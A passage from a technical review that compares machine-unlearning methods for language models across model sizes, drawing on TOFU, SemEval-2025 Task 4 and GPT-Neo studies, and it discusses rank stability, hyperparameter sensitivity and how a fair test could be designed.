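The order of methods on MMLU hardly changed between 1B and 8B. RMU lowered scores the most in five of the six columns, and the other three methods were never more than 0.7 points apart. A developer who wanted to preserve MMLU performance would have avoided RMU at both sizes.

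Larger models had no such advantage on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. The losses were 3.1 to 3.6 points at 1B, 4.1 to 5.3 at 3B and 3.1 to 4.4 at 8B. The MMLU figures also warrant caution, because in a separate table the 8B model scores only 52% to 55% after unlearning 5% of the facts, compared with 65% to 67% after unlearning 10%. Removing fewer facts should not do more harm, so the two tables probably come from different test set-ups.

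Borisiuk and colleagues repeated the 10% test on Gemma 7B, which is close in size to the largest Llama model. For rare facts, selectivity was 0.26 for GA, 0.24 for GradDiff, 0.22 for NPO and 0.06 for RMU, so GA ranked first and RMU last, as on Llama 8B. For popular facts, GA, GradDiff and NPO each made Gemma forget less than 7%, while RMU made it forget 19% but lowered the retain-set score by 36%. NPO made Gemma forget only 4% of the popular facts, compared with 59% for Llama 8B. Borisiuk and colleagues interpret the Gemma results as confirming the pattern on Llama, but the two models failed in different ways. When used on popular facts, GA and NPO made Llama 8B forget them and lose other knowledge too, but barely changed Gemma.

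### Three larger comparisons on TOFU

Comparisons on TOFU include more methods, which makes tau more informative. Three papers from 2026 tested between seven and eleven methods on 1B and 8B Llama models. Their results are better evidence about size than the older TOFU results for Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B, because those two models come from different families.

*UnlearningSoup* compares seven methods that its researchers tuned separately on each model. The main score is the root mean square of erasing quality and retention quality on a ten-point scale. This is a weak way to reward balance, because a model with perfect erasure and no retention would score 7.07, which is higher than tuned GradDiff or NPO scored on any model in the paper.

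*Learning What to Forget* reports results at both sizes for eight methods. Its researchers asked each model paraphrased questions, sometimes with other examples in front, and a second language model graded the answers. For each forget-set question, they counted only the worst leak. Their summary score is selectivity with negative values set to zero. They searched all the settings at 1B but retuned only the learning rate at 8B.

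In the third paper, *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) study whether a company can prove that it deleted someone's data. They ran eleven existing methods at 1B, 3B and 8B and measured how many of the names, numbers and other content words in the correct answer appeared in the model's answer, ignoring words already in the question. Their tables omit the starting scores needed to calculate selectivity directly. But a model fine-tuned on all of TOFU should start with about the same score on the retain and forget sets, so the retain-set score minus the forget-set score should put the methods in the same order as selectivity.

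Ranking the methods by each paper's main score, or by this difference for Tiwary and colleagues, gives the following results:

| Comparison | Authors removed | Methods | Tau | Best on small model | Best on large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *UnlearningSoup*, Llama 1B and 8B | 10% | 7 | 0.90 | BS-T | BS-T |
| *UnlearningSoup*, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B | 10% | 7 | 0.43 | BS-T | BS-T |
| *Learning What to Forget*, Llama 1B and 8B | 10% | 8 | 0.64 | JensUn | ATWU |
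| *Learning What to Forget*, Llama 1B and 8B | 5% | 8 | 0.21 | ATWU | JensUn |
| *Learning What to Forget*, Llama 1B and 8B | 1% | 8 | 0.25 | DPO | DPO |
| Tiwary and colleagues, Llama 1B and 8B | 10% | 11 | 0.44 | WGA | RMU and WGA (tied) |
| Tiwary and colleagues, Llama 1B and 8B | 5% | 11 | 0.49 | DPO | RMU |
| Tiwary and colleagues, Llama 1B and 8B | 1% | 11 | 0.71 | DPO | DPO |

BS-T and WGA are forms of gradient ascent that weight some tokens more than others. DPO trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know". JensUn replaces the usual losses with a bounded measure of the distance between two probability distributions. ATWU, the new method in *Learning What to Forget*, learns during unlearning which tokens carry the information to remove.

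All eight taus are positive, and their average is 0.51, so about 75% of pairs of methods keep their order. If the orders at the two sizes were unrelated, tau would average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.32 for seven methods, 0.29 for eight and 0.23 for eleven. The values of 0.21, 0.25 and 0.43 in the table are compatible with chance, and the other five probably aren't. However, the eight comparisons are not independent, because they share a benchmark and many of the methods.

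The top and bottom of the rankings are more stable than tau suggests. Across the nine rankings from Tiwary and colleagues' results, which cover three model sizes and three forget sets, WGA is always in the top three and GA is always in the bottom four. The methods between them move the most. When the models had to forget 10% of the authors, DPO was eighth at 1B, first at 3B and tied for third at 8B. GradDiff fell from a tie for sixth at 1B to last at 8B, where it scored only 0.016 on the retain set.

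A single unstable method can also lower tau considerably. In *Learning What to Forget*, the 1B model lost 97% of its retain-set performance when JensUn removed 5% of the authors, but only 15% when it removed 10%. The researchers had chosen JensUn's settings on the larger forget set. Without JensUn, tau for the 5% task rises from 0.21 to 0.62.

The 3B models do not consistently fall between the other two sizes here either. On Llama in *UnlearningSoup*, tau is 0.90 between 1B and 8B but only 0.52 between 1B and 3B, because WGA and SatImp, another token-weighting method, rise to second and third place at 3B and fall back at 8B. In Tiwary and colleagues' results for the 10% forget set, tau is 0.47 between 1B and 3B and 0.56 between 3B and 8B. They also ran the eleven methods at 3B and 8B on RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures, where the same calculation gives a tau of 0.45 for the largest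 forget set. That calculation assumes equal starting scores, which is less safe for real people than for invented authors.

### Papers disagree as much as sizes do

All three papers tested five of the same methods on TOFU's 10% forget set, with Llama models of the same two sizes. The table ranks those five by each paper's results.

| Method | *UnlearningSoup*, 1B | *UnlearningSoup*, 8B | *Learning What to Forget*, 1B | *Learning What to Forget*, 8B | Tiwary and colleagues, 1B | Tiwary and colleagues, 8B |
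|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| SatImp | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| SimNPO | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| NPO | 5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GradDiff | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Within the three papers, tau between 1B and 8B is 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, an average of 0.6. Between papers, tau is 0.6 for every pair at 8B, and 0.8, 0 and −0.2 at 1B, an average of 0.2. For these five methods, moving from 1B to 8B changed the order on average no more than moving between papers at 8B, and less than moving between papers at 1B.

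The papers use different metrics and amounts of tuning, and either could explain why their rankings disagree. The rankings agree more closely at 8B, where all three papers put NPO fourth and GradDiff fifth. This may be because the 8B models have learned the forget set better before unlearning, which leaves more room for real differences between methods to appear. But with only five methods, the rank of one method can greatly affect the agreement, and NPO's second place at 1B in *Learning What to Forget* accounts for much of the weaker agreement at that size.

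RMU is not in the table because two of the papers have no 1B result for it, but its results at 8B vary even more. It tied for first among eleven methods in Tiwary and colleagues' test. In *Learning What to Forget* it scored 85.9 out of 100, behind only ATWU and JensUn. On UNLamb it came last of four, with a selectivity below zero. A developer who had results from only one of these papers could conclude that RMU is one of the best methods at 8B or one of the worst, depending on the paper.

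### Does SimNPO overtake NPO as models grow?

The formulas for NPO and SimNPO suggest that NPO will fall behind SimNPO as models memorise more of the forget set. The same three papers provide a test of this prediction.

*Learning What to Forget* fits the prediction. On its 10% forget set, NPO scored 54.6 and SimNPO 33.9 at 1B, while at 8B SimNPO scored 62.8 and NPO 43.0. The order also reversed on the 5% and 1% forget sets, although SimNPO led at 8B by only 0.6 points on the 5% set and 2.2 on the 1% set. Before unlearning, the 8B model had indeed memorised more of the 10% forget set. Its extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer a model can complete by itself, was 0.98, compared with 0.71 for the 1B model.

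In the other two papers, by contrast, SimNPO's lead over NPO shrank as the models grew. In *UnlearningSoup*, SimNPO led at every size, but its lead fell from 1.17 points on Llama 1B to 0.49 on Llama 8B, and from 0.74 on Qwen 1.5B to 0.21 on Qwen 7B. In Tiwary and colleagues' results for the 10% forget set, the lead fell from 0.29 at 1B to 0.01 at 8B. These leads shrank mainly because NPO improved. Its retain-set score rose from 0.19 on Tiwary and colleagues' 1B model to 0.60 on their 8B model, while SimNPO's barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.60.

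Therefore, only one of the three papers supports the prediction. Any effect of NPO's weights on well-memorised examples is too small to detect given the differences in tuning and measurement.

### What choosing on a small model would cost

A developer only needs a method that works well on the target model, not the full order of methods. A useful test is to apply the small model's best method to the large model and measure how far it falls short of the large model's best method.

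In five of the eight TOFU comparisons, choosing the small-model winner for the large model loses no performance, because that method also comes first or ties for first there. In the other three, a different method does better on the large model. In Tiwary and colleagues' 5% test, DPO won at 1B but scored 0.89 at 8B, where RMU led with 0.98. In *Learning What to Forget*, the small-model winner scored 88.3 on the large model with the 10% forget set, while the best method scored 91.7. With the 5% forget set, the scores were 78.2 and 88.3.

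Those last two gaps involve JensUn, which few developers would choose. The judge compared the unlearned models' answers to ordinary instructions with the original models' answers, and a score of 50% means the two are equally good. After removing 10% of the authors, JensUn scored 23.5% at 1B and 11% at 8B, and its text had become highly repetitive. Without JensUn, ATWU ranks first at both sizes on both forget sets.

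This is encouraging for anyone who has to choose a method using a small model, but the winning methods, ATWU and Balanced Subnet, were each tested by the researchers who developed them and had the most experience in making them work. BS-T is a better test because *UnlearningSoup* includes it only as an existing method. BS-T had the highest main score on all six Llama and Qwen models.

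## How much of the apparent effect of size comes from settings and starting points?

Settings and starting points probably account for a large part of the apparent effect of size. The best evidence comes from SemEval-2025 Task 4, an unlearning competition whose organisers ran the same teams' code on 1B and 7B versions of OLMo, an open language model. The same team won at both sizes. The rankings below it differed, but a minimum score on MMLU, a programming error and the number of training steps explain much of the difference.

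The organisers, Ramakrishna and colleagues, first trained both models to memorise invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. About half the documents formed the forget set and the rest the retain set. Teams submitted code, which the organisers ran on private data.

### How the competition scored the teams

The final score is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1.

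The *task aggregate* combines scores from twelve tests. The model completes passages and answers questions about each of the three kinds of document, in both the forget set and the retain set. Each forget-set score is subtracted from one. The aggregate is a harmonic mean, like TOFU's model utility, so it is zero if any of the twelve values is zero.

The *membership-inference score* (MIA score) comes from a privacy attack that uses the model's loss to guess which Wikipedia biographies it was trained on. The attack's success rate, called AUC, is 0.5 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The score is

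$$\text{MIA score} = 1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$$

A model gets a score near zero if it has forgotten too little (AUC near 1) or if unlearning has pushed it too far (AUC near 0). In the second case, the AUC is near 0 because the model's loss on the forget-set texts is now higher than on texts it never saw.

The third number is accuracy on MMLU. These are the top five teams at each size:

| Model | Team | Final score | Task aggregate | MIA score | MMLU |
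|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | AILS-NTUA | 0.706 | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 |
| 7B | ZJUKLAB | 0.487 | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 |
| 7B | YNU | 0.470 | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 |
| 7B | Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.376 | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 |
| 7B | ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.326 | 0.496 | 0.000 | 0.481 |
| 1B | AILS-NTUA | 0.688 | 0.964 | 0.857 | 0.242 |
| 1B | SHA256 | 0.652 | 0.973 | 0.741 | 0.243 |
| 1B | Atyaephyra | 0.586 | 0.887 | 0.622 | 0.248 |
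| 1B | Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.485 | 0.412 | 0.793 | 0.250 |
| 1B | ZJUKLAB | 0.483 | 0.915 | 0.292 | 0.243 |

Three teams appear at both sizes. AILS-NTUA is first each time, while ZJUKLAB and Mr. Snuffleupagus swap places, although only 0.002 separates them at 1B. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size. Each team could submit up to five programs and the organisers counted the best one, so a team's two results may come from different code. In addition, only the 7B model had been trained to follow instructions.

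Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025, *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*) won with GradDiff and LoRA. They split the forget set into chunks of 32 examples, trained on one chunk at a time, and used seven retain-set examples for every forget-set example. They chose these settings on the 7B model, and the method then won at 1B too. The organisers' GradDiff baseline scored only 0.243 at 7B, with a task aggregate of zero. The same basic loss therefore produced both the winning entry and one of the failures, depending on how the researchers trained with it.

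### A minimum score that made sense for only one model

SHA256 came second at 1B. At 7B it scored 0.711, which would have been the highest score, but the organisers disqualified it because the model's MMLU accuracy had fallen to 0.275. They required at least 0.371, which is 75% of the 7B model's original 0.494.

The competition needed such a rule because a ruined model can still get a high final score. Gradient ascent left the 7B model with a task aggregate of zero and an MMLU accuracy of 0.269, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing. But its MIA score was 0.912, which raised its final score to 0.394, above the fourth-place team's 0.376.

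The organisers set no minimum MMLU accuracy for the 1B model, and a similar one would have been useless. Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, give the 1B model's original accuracy as 0.27, so a minimum of 75% of that would be 0.20, which a model could pass by guessing. The intact 1B model also scored about the same as the 7B model ruined by gradient ascent, so MMLU cannot distinguish an intact 1B model from a broken one, a problem statisticians call a floor effect.

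If we count only accuracy above chance (0.25), SHA256's method removed about 90% of the 7B model's score. All five leading entries at 1B ended at or below chance, but the 1B model had started only about 0.02 above it. SHA256's method may have damaged the 1B model just as badly as the 7B model without any sign of it in the results.

The rule also changes how well the two rankings agree. For the four teams whose scores at both sizes are given above, Kendall's tau is 0.33 if SHA256's 7B score counts and 0 if the disqualification puts the team last. *NeuroReset*, by Bhavankar, Sevalia and colleagues, reports another change in standing, from a score of 0.420 and an honorary mention at 7B to 0.36 and thirteenth place at 1B. The NeuroReset team's 7B score was higher than the fourth-placed team's, so the organisers must have left it out of the official ranking.

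Agrawal and Huang trained only the first six layers of each model. They blame the damage at 7B partly on overfitting, because the private data was about twice as large as the public data, and they suggest that larger models need fewer update steps. On the public data, the 7B model's MMLU accuracy after eight epochs (passes through the data) was between 0.41 and 0.48, depending on which parts of those layers they trained, and always above the minimum. Doubling the data doubles the updates per epoch, so a shorter run might have kept SHA256 in the 7B ranking.

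### A programming error and a better comparison

Atyaephyra came third at 1B but was not in the top five at 7B. Bronec and Helcl (2025) explain in *Atyaephyra at SemEval-2025 Task 4* that an error in their script stopped the 7B run after three epochs instead of 20. They fixed it before the 1B evaluation. Someone reading only the leaderboards could mistake the result of this error for an effect of model size.

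Their own experiments are more informative than their official results. They ran NPO with LoRA on both models, using the same learning rate and five random seeds, and varied the weights on two terms that protect the retain set. This table gives the average final score and its standard deviation on the public validation data:

| Weight on retain-set training | Weight on KL penalty | 1B, 20 epochs | 7B, 20 epochs | 7B, 10 epochs |
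|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.401 ± 0.029 | 0.429 ± 0.043 | 0.516 ± 0.089 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.494 ± 0.038 | 0.489 ± 0.074 | 0.395 ± 0.069 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.470 ± 0.084 | 0.507 ± 0.072 | 0.327 ± 0.027 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.341 ± 0.040 | 0.367 ± 0.021 | 0.503 ± 0.056 |

The number of epochs changed the order of these four variants much more than model size did. On the 7B model, tau between the orders at 10 and 20 epochs is −0.67. After 20 epochs, tau between the 1B and 7B orders is 0.67, and the only pair that swaps places differs by about 0.02 at each size, well within the variation between seeds.

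Bronec and Helcl found that adding the KL penalty to retain-set training slowed unlearning. After ten epochs, the variant without the penalty had forgotten enough to get a good MIA score. The variants with both terms had not, but they caught up by 20 epochs. All four variants are forms of NPO, so this experiment does not compare NPO with other methods, but comparisons between methods that forget at different speeds would also depend on the number of epochs.

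### Small changes with large effects on the score

The winning method was also sensitive to the length of training. When Premptis and colleagues trained for four epochs per chunk, the AUC was 0.94, which gives an MIA score of 0.12. With seven epochs, the AUC was 0.29 and the MIA score 0.58. An AUC between these two would give a perfect MIA score. Going from 0.12 to a perfect score would raise the final score by 0.29, which is more than the 0.22 gap between first and second place at 7B.

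Even with fixed settings, changing the data can have a similar effect. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, merged a model that had forgotten too much with one that had forgotten too little. On the public data, the merged 7B model had an AUC of 0.501 and a final score of 0.806, well above the winning score. On the organisers' private data, their method's MIA score was only 0.048 and its final score 0.487. They suggest that differences between the datasets caused the drop. A single run on one dataset is weak evidence that model size changes the ranking of methods.

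### The same learning rate at two sizes

The organisers also tested four standard methods: GA, GradDiff, NPO, and GA with a KL penalty. They used ten epochs and a learning rate of 0.00001 for both models. Ramakrishna and colleagues report that these settings removed too much from the 7B model and too little from the 1B model.

In the 7B runs in *LUME* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), GA, GradDiff and GA with a KL penalty all reduced scores to zero on both the forget and retain sets, although GradDiff's retain-set scores later began to recover. NPO's scores fell towards zero more slowly. GA lowered MMLU scores the most, followed by GA with a KL penalty, GradDiff and NPO.

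These baselines fit two explanations equally well. Larger models may forget more readily and suffer more damage, or the learning rate may have been too high for one model and too low for the other. Such a mismatch can also change how the methods rank. Settings that are too strong make a cautious method such as NPO look good because it leaves some knowledge intact, while settings that are too weak make an aggressive method look good because it is the only one that forgets anything.

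Sun and Li (2025), in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, tested several learning rates on both models. Their forget loss is one divided by the ordinary training loss, so minimizing it makes the forget-set answers less likely. These are the results after five epochs with LoRA. The "full recipe" adds retain-set training and splits long answers into shorter examples.

| Recipe | Learning rate | 1B: MIA score | 1B: MMLU | 7B: MIA score | 7B: MMLU |
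|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.000001 | 0.000 | 0.277 | 0.000 | 0.508 |
| Full recipe | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 0.279 | 0.594 | 0.487 |
| Full recipe | 0.0001 | 0.593 | 0.275 | 0.747 | 0.466 |
| Forget loss only | 0.000001 | 0.000 | 0.275 | 0.000 | 0.508 |
| Forget loss only | 0.00001 | 0.141 | 0.273 | 0.915 | 0.244 |
| Forget loss only | 0.0001 | 0.991 | 0.229 | 0.984 | 0.229 |

With the full recipe, the 1B model needed a learning rate of 0.0001 to reach the MIA score that the 7B model reached at 0.00001. With the forget loss alone, a rate of 0.00001 destroyed the 7B model's MMLU performance but hardly changed the 1B model's. A researcher who tested only 0.00001 would therefore see a much larger difference between the sizes than one who tested only 0.0001.

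The table above leaves out Sun and Li's task aggregate because that column seems to contain the final score by mistake. In runs that changed almost nothing, the listed aggregate equals one third of the MMLU score.

### Why a wider model may change more at the same rate

One possible explanation involves the Adam optimiser. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient, $m$, by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, $v$:

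$$\Delta W_{ij} \approx -\eta\,\frac{m_{ij}}{\sqrt{v_{ij}}}$$

The fraction is usually somewhere near 1 or −1 whether the gradient is large or small, so each step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. Now consider one output of a layer with $n$ inputs, $y_i = \sum_j W_{ij}x_j$. The gradient for $W_{ij}$ is proportional to $x_j$, so the weight changes line up with the inputs and their effects add together:

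$$|\Delta y_i| \approx \eta\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_j| \approx \eta\,n\,\overline{|x|}$$

where $\overline{|x|}$ is the average size of an input. If the layer is twice as wide, the same learning rate changes its output about twice as much. The original output does not grow in the same way, because wider networks begin training with smaller weights.

*Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with *maximal-update parametrisation*, a set of rules that adjusts starting weights and learning rates to the network's width. For hidden layers trained with Adam, the learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. Bronec and Helcl give the layer widths as 2,048 for OLMo 1B and 4,096 for OLMo 7B, so under this rule the 7B model would use half the 1B model's learning rate. A 70B model with a width of 8,192 would use a quarter of it.

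The evidence for the rule comes from training models from scratch. When the researchers copied settings from a translation model to one four times as wide without the rule, training diverged. With the rule, they tuned a model of about 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

Applying this to unlearning is an inference. Unlearning starts from a trained model and uses little data, and *Tensor Programs V* warns that copied settings may not work when fine-tuning on small datasets. Width also predicts only a factor of two between the OLMo models, much less than the factor of ten in Sun and Li's results. Sun and Li also used LoRA, where the argument is weaker. LoRA adds $BAx$ to a layer's output. $B$ starts at zero and has only $r$ inputs at any model width, so the first updates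 have about the same effect in wide and narrow models. Only later changes to $A$, which has $n$ inputs, have effects that grow with width.

### Stronger memorisation can hide the difference

Larger models usually memorise the forget set better than smaller ones given the same fine-tuning. In the UNLamb experiments, for example, the 1B model started with less than half the 8B model's score on popular facts. A model that has learned an answer better has to change more before it stops giving that answer.

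Suppose a small model gives a forget-set answer a probability of 0.70, a large model gives it 0.98, and unlearning has to lower both to 0.10. A model computes probabilities from raw scores, and the required change in the raw score is the difference in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. That difference is 3.0 for the small model and 6.1 for the large one. If the large model is also twice as wide and each step changes its output twice as much, both models need about the same number of steps. Because the two effects cancel, a researcher could wrongly conclude that size affects neither the starting probability nor the change per step.

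Memorisation probably offset less of the effect of size in the SemEval competition, because both models knew the forget set thoroughly before unlearning. *LUME* describes complete memorisation, and Sun and Li's MIA scores are zero at both sizes when the learning rate is too low to change anything, which fits an attack that always succeeds. The smaller offset may be why the 7B model moved so much faster at the same learning rate. However, two models that reproduce the text exactly can still differ in how strongly they memorised it, since one may give each correct word a probability of 0.95 and the other 0.999.

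With some losses, stronger memorisation speeds up forgetting. The gradient of Sun and Li's forget loss is the ordinary gradient divided by the square of the training loss, with the sign reversed, so an example with a training loss of 0.1 gets four times the weight of one with a loss of 0.2. NPO's weights start out equal and shrink only as the model unlearns each example, so well-memorised examples get no extra weight. A difference in starting memorisation can therefore favour one method over another even when model size itself has no effect.

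### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use a single model family and at least four sizes, either all with instruction training or all without it. Two sizes are too few to show a trend, because even if size had no effect, the gap between two methods would grow from the smaller model to the larger one half the time. Across four sizes, it would grow at every step only once in 24 times. Qwen2.5 would be suitable because it comes in seven sizes, from 0.5B to 72B.

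The models should also have memorised the forget set equally well before unlearning begins. Researchers usually fine-tune every model for the same number of epochs, but they could stop each one when its loss on the forget set reaches a chosen value. Loss is a better target than ROUGE because it keeps falling after the model can reproduce the text. Developers also need results after equal fine-tuning, because in practice larger models memorise more. Comparing the two sets of results would show how much of any size effect comes from differences in memorisation.

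Every method needs the same number of tuning trials at every model size, and those trials need to cover a range of learning rates. Sun and Li's results suggest that the range should span at least a factor of 100. Copying settings from the smallest model, or dividing the learning rate by width without checking the result, would favour the methods least sensitive to their settings.

Researchers should compare utility at equal forgetting. In Agrawal and Huang's tests on the 7B model, training all parts of the first six layers left the model answering 15% of the forget-set questions correctly and scoring 0.410 on MMLU. When they trained only the MLP blocks, which hold much of a model's factual knowledge, it answered 29% correctly and scored 0.477. They preferred the second version because it did less damage, but it had also forgotten less.

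To avoid this, researchers can save checkpoints during each run and estimate utility at one chosen level of forgetting. A sensible target is the forget-set accuracy of a model retrained on the retain set alone. The one that Premptis and colleagues trained still answered 8% of the forget-set questions correctly, so a method that reaches zero forgets more than the target requires.

The utility tests must be ones on which even the smallest model scores well above chance, and some should require written answers. Xu and colleagues' 7B model kept an MMLU score of 0.48 after unlearning, but its score on 50 simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, fell from 0.88 to 0.35, and it sometimes answered with a string of sixes.

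Repeated runs are also essential. In Bronec and Helcl's experiments at 7B, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.02 to 0.09. With a standard deviation of 0.07, five seeds per method can reliably separate two methods only if their scores differ by at least about 0.09. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 16 seeds per method.

Such a test would take a lot of compute, but it is possible. Suppose researchers compare eight methods on models of 0.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B, with 27 tuning trials and five final runs for each method at each size. If a run takes 15 minutes per billion parameters, as it does for TOFU's 1B model, the total is about 1,600 GPU-hours. Adding a 72B model raises it to about 6,200. These estimates exclude the compute for fine-tuning before unlearning and for training the retrained models.

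The researchers can then calculate tau between each pair of sizes, along with its uncertainty. For every method and size, they draw five results at random from the five final runs, allowing repeats, and rank the methods by their averages. They repeat this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the tau values as an approximate interval. They also need tau between two separate sets of seeds at the same size. Size has changed the order only if tau between sizes is clearly lower than this same-size tau.

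## Do larger models lose less general ability when they unlearn?

Larger models sometimes lose less general ability when they unlearn. They nearly always finish with higher utility, but they also start with more. In studies that measured utility both before and after unlearning, larger models tended to lose less when the forget set was small, but this advantage was unreliable with bigger forget sets. Protecting other knowledge during training, for example with a KL penalty, made more difference than model size.

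### Gradient ascent on three sizes of GPT-Neo

An early study of this question is *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022). It used the open GPT-Neo models with 125M, 1.3B and 2.7B parameters, all trained on a large text collection called the Pile. The researchers ran gradient ascent (GA) on 32 passages, each 200 tokens long, that are easy to extract from these models.

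They stopped each run when two measures were no higher than the model's average on 10,000 passages it had never seen, which was the point at which a passage counted as forgotten. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens a model predicts correctly when it sees the true text up to that point. Extraction likelihood measures how many ten-token sequences from the rest of a passage the model reproduces when given the opening, averaged over openings of different lengths. The threshold for memorisation accuracy was 30% for the 125M model and 34% for the 2.7B model. This rule makes the sizes easier to compare, because every model has to forget to about the level of unseen text.

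The table gives averages over five random forget sets. Accuracy covers nine tests of language, common sense and science. The dialogue score measures word overlap between the model's replies and reference replies. The last column shows results for differentially private decoding, an inference-time method described below.

| Model | Epochs of GA | Accuracy before | Accuracy after GA | Dialogue before | Dialogue after GA | Dialogue with private decoding |
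|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 17.2 | 43.4 | 39.9 | 9.4 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| 1.3B | 13.8 | 49.8 | 49.7 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 2.7B | 10.8 | 52.3 | 51.9 | 11.5 | 11.1 | 6.9 |

Jang and colleagues concluded that larger models are strong unlearners. Their smallest model lost 3.5 points of accuracy and almost three quarters of its dialogue score, while the largest lost 0.4 points of accuracy and less than 4% of its dialogue score. The largest model also needed fewer epochs to unlearn.

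Small size made a collapse more likely, but the 125M model did not collapse in every run. On three of the five forget sets, it kept an accuracy of at least 41.5. On the other two, its accuracy fell to 38.0 and 35.9, mainly because its score on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, dropped from 38 to 17 in one run and to 3 in the other. Its Lambada score rose in the remaining three runs.

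The choice of learning rate may also have favoured the larger models. Jang and colleagues tested several rates on the 1.3B model and then used 0.00005 at every size. Wider models tend to change more per step at the same rate, which could partly explain why the larger models needed fewer epochs. The rate may also have been a poor choice for the 125M model.

The two larger models rank differently on perplexity. On the Pile, GA raised it by 38% for the 1.3B model and 72% for the 2.7B model, though accuracy hardly changed in either. Jang and colleagues think GA spreads probability more evenly over the vocabulary without often changing which word is most likely. The 125M model's perplexity rose far more, from 18 to 578.

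### Two methods swap places

To choose each word, differentially private decoding mixes the model's next-word scores with a uniform distribution over all words and samples from the mixture. Jang and colleagues adjusted the mixture until the forget set met their criterion.

The comparison between private decoding and GA is one of the clearest cases of model size changing which method works better. At 125M, private decoding kept much more dialogue ability than GA, with a score of 7.3 against 2.6, but at 2.7B it kept much less, 6.9 against 11.1. GA scored below 7.3 on all five forget sets at 125M and above 6.9 on all five at 2.7B, so the reversal does not depend on a single run.

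The comparison is somewhat unfair to private decoding on the larger models. At 2.7B it lowered memorisation accuracy to 24%, ten points below the required 34%, while GA stopped at 31%. A gentler mixture might have met the criterion and kept more dialogue ability. But it would have had to gain more than four points on dialogue to match GA, and the unmodified model scored only 11.5.

*To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024) found the same reversal with 16 passages, and tested three more methods. Task arithmetic fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set, then subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original:

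$$\theta_{\text{unlearned}} = \theta - (\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta)$$

Selective GA applies gradient ascent only to the passages that the model still remembers too well. The third method runs selective GA first and task arithmetic second. The dialogue scores were:

| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 10.27 | 12.86 | 11.23 |
| Selective GA, then task arithmetic | 7.37 | 12.52 | 11.34 |
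| Task arithmetic | 7.18 | 9.60 | 10.03 |
| Private decoding | 6.23 | 6.52 | 6.27 |
| GA | 2.28 | 11.34 | 10.99 |
| Selective GA | 1.86 | 12.63 | 10.94 |

Kendall's tau is −0.2 between the method rankings at 125M and 1.3B, and 0.6 between those at 1.3B and 2.7B, so most of the reordering happens between 125M and 1.3B. The two forms of gradient ascent badly damage the smallest model but barely harm the others, so they move from the bottom of the ranking to the top half. At 2.7B, the best three methods are within 0.4 points of each other, so their order means little.

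Task arithmetic fell in the ranking even though it kept more of the dialogue score at 2.7B (89%) than at 125M (70%), because GA improved much more. On the nine accuracy tests, however, task arithmetic did poorly with the largest model, lowering the score by 7.4 points while GA lowered it by 0.7.

These reversals are a reason not to choose a method based on results from a 125M model. They are weaker evidence that rankings would also change between 8B and 70B, because they depend on GA destroying the smallest model, and with forget sets of this size GA no longer did that at 1.3B.

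### A larger forget set removes much of the advantage

Jang and colleagues also made the models forget 128 passages at once. Averaged over the five forget sets, accuracy fell by 7.5 points at 125M, 5.7 at 1.3B and 7.9 at 2.7B, so the largest model lost slightly more than the smallest.

The averages combine good and bad runs. At 2.7B, three runs lost between 2 and 4 points, and the other two lost 14 and 18. The median loss was 7.4 points for the smallest model and 3.8 and 3.9 for the two larger ones. The larger models therefore did better in a typical run, but their general ability occasionally collapsed. A developer who unlearns once needs to know about that risk as much as about the average.

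Losses in percentage points also understate the damage to a small model whose score starts close to chance. Random guessing would average about 31% on the nine tests. The mean loss is 60% of the 125M model's margin above that level, 30% of the 1.3B model's and 37% of the 2.7B model's.

*Learn while Unlearn* (2024) repeated the experiment on the same three models, also with 128 passages. GA sharply reduced accuracy at every size, from 43.5 to 35.1 at 125M, from 49.7 to 34.0 at 1.3B and from 52.4 to 34.0 at 2.7B. The larger models lost more points because they started higher and all three ended near the level of guessing. GA also cut memorisation accuracy to between 8% and 19%, much further than the 60% the paper's criterion required.

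Other methods in the same experiment did far less harm. The paper's own method, ICU, combines a forget loss with training on similar text and a KL penalty. Models of any size lost at most 0.7 points with ICU, and at most 2.3 with a simpler method that uses a KL penalty. When a method does this little damage to a 125M model, a larger model can hardly lose less. The five methods ranked almost the same by accuracy at all three sizes, with ICU first, DPO fourth and GA last.

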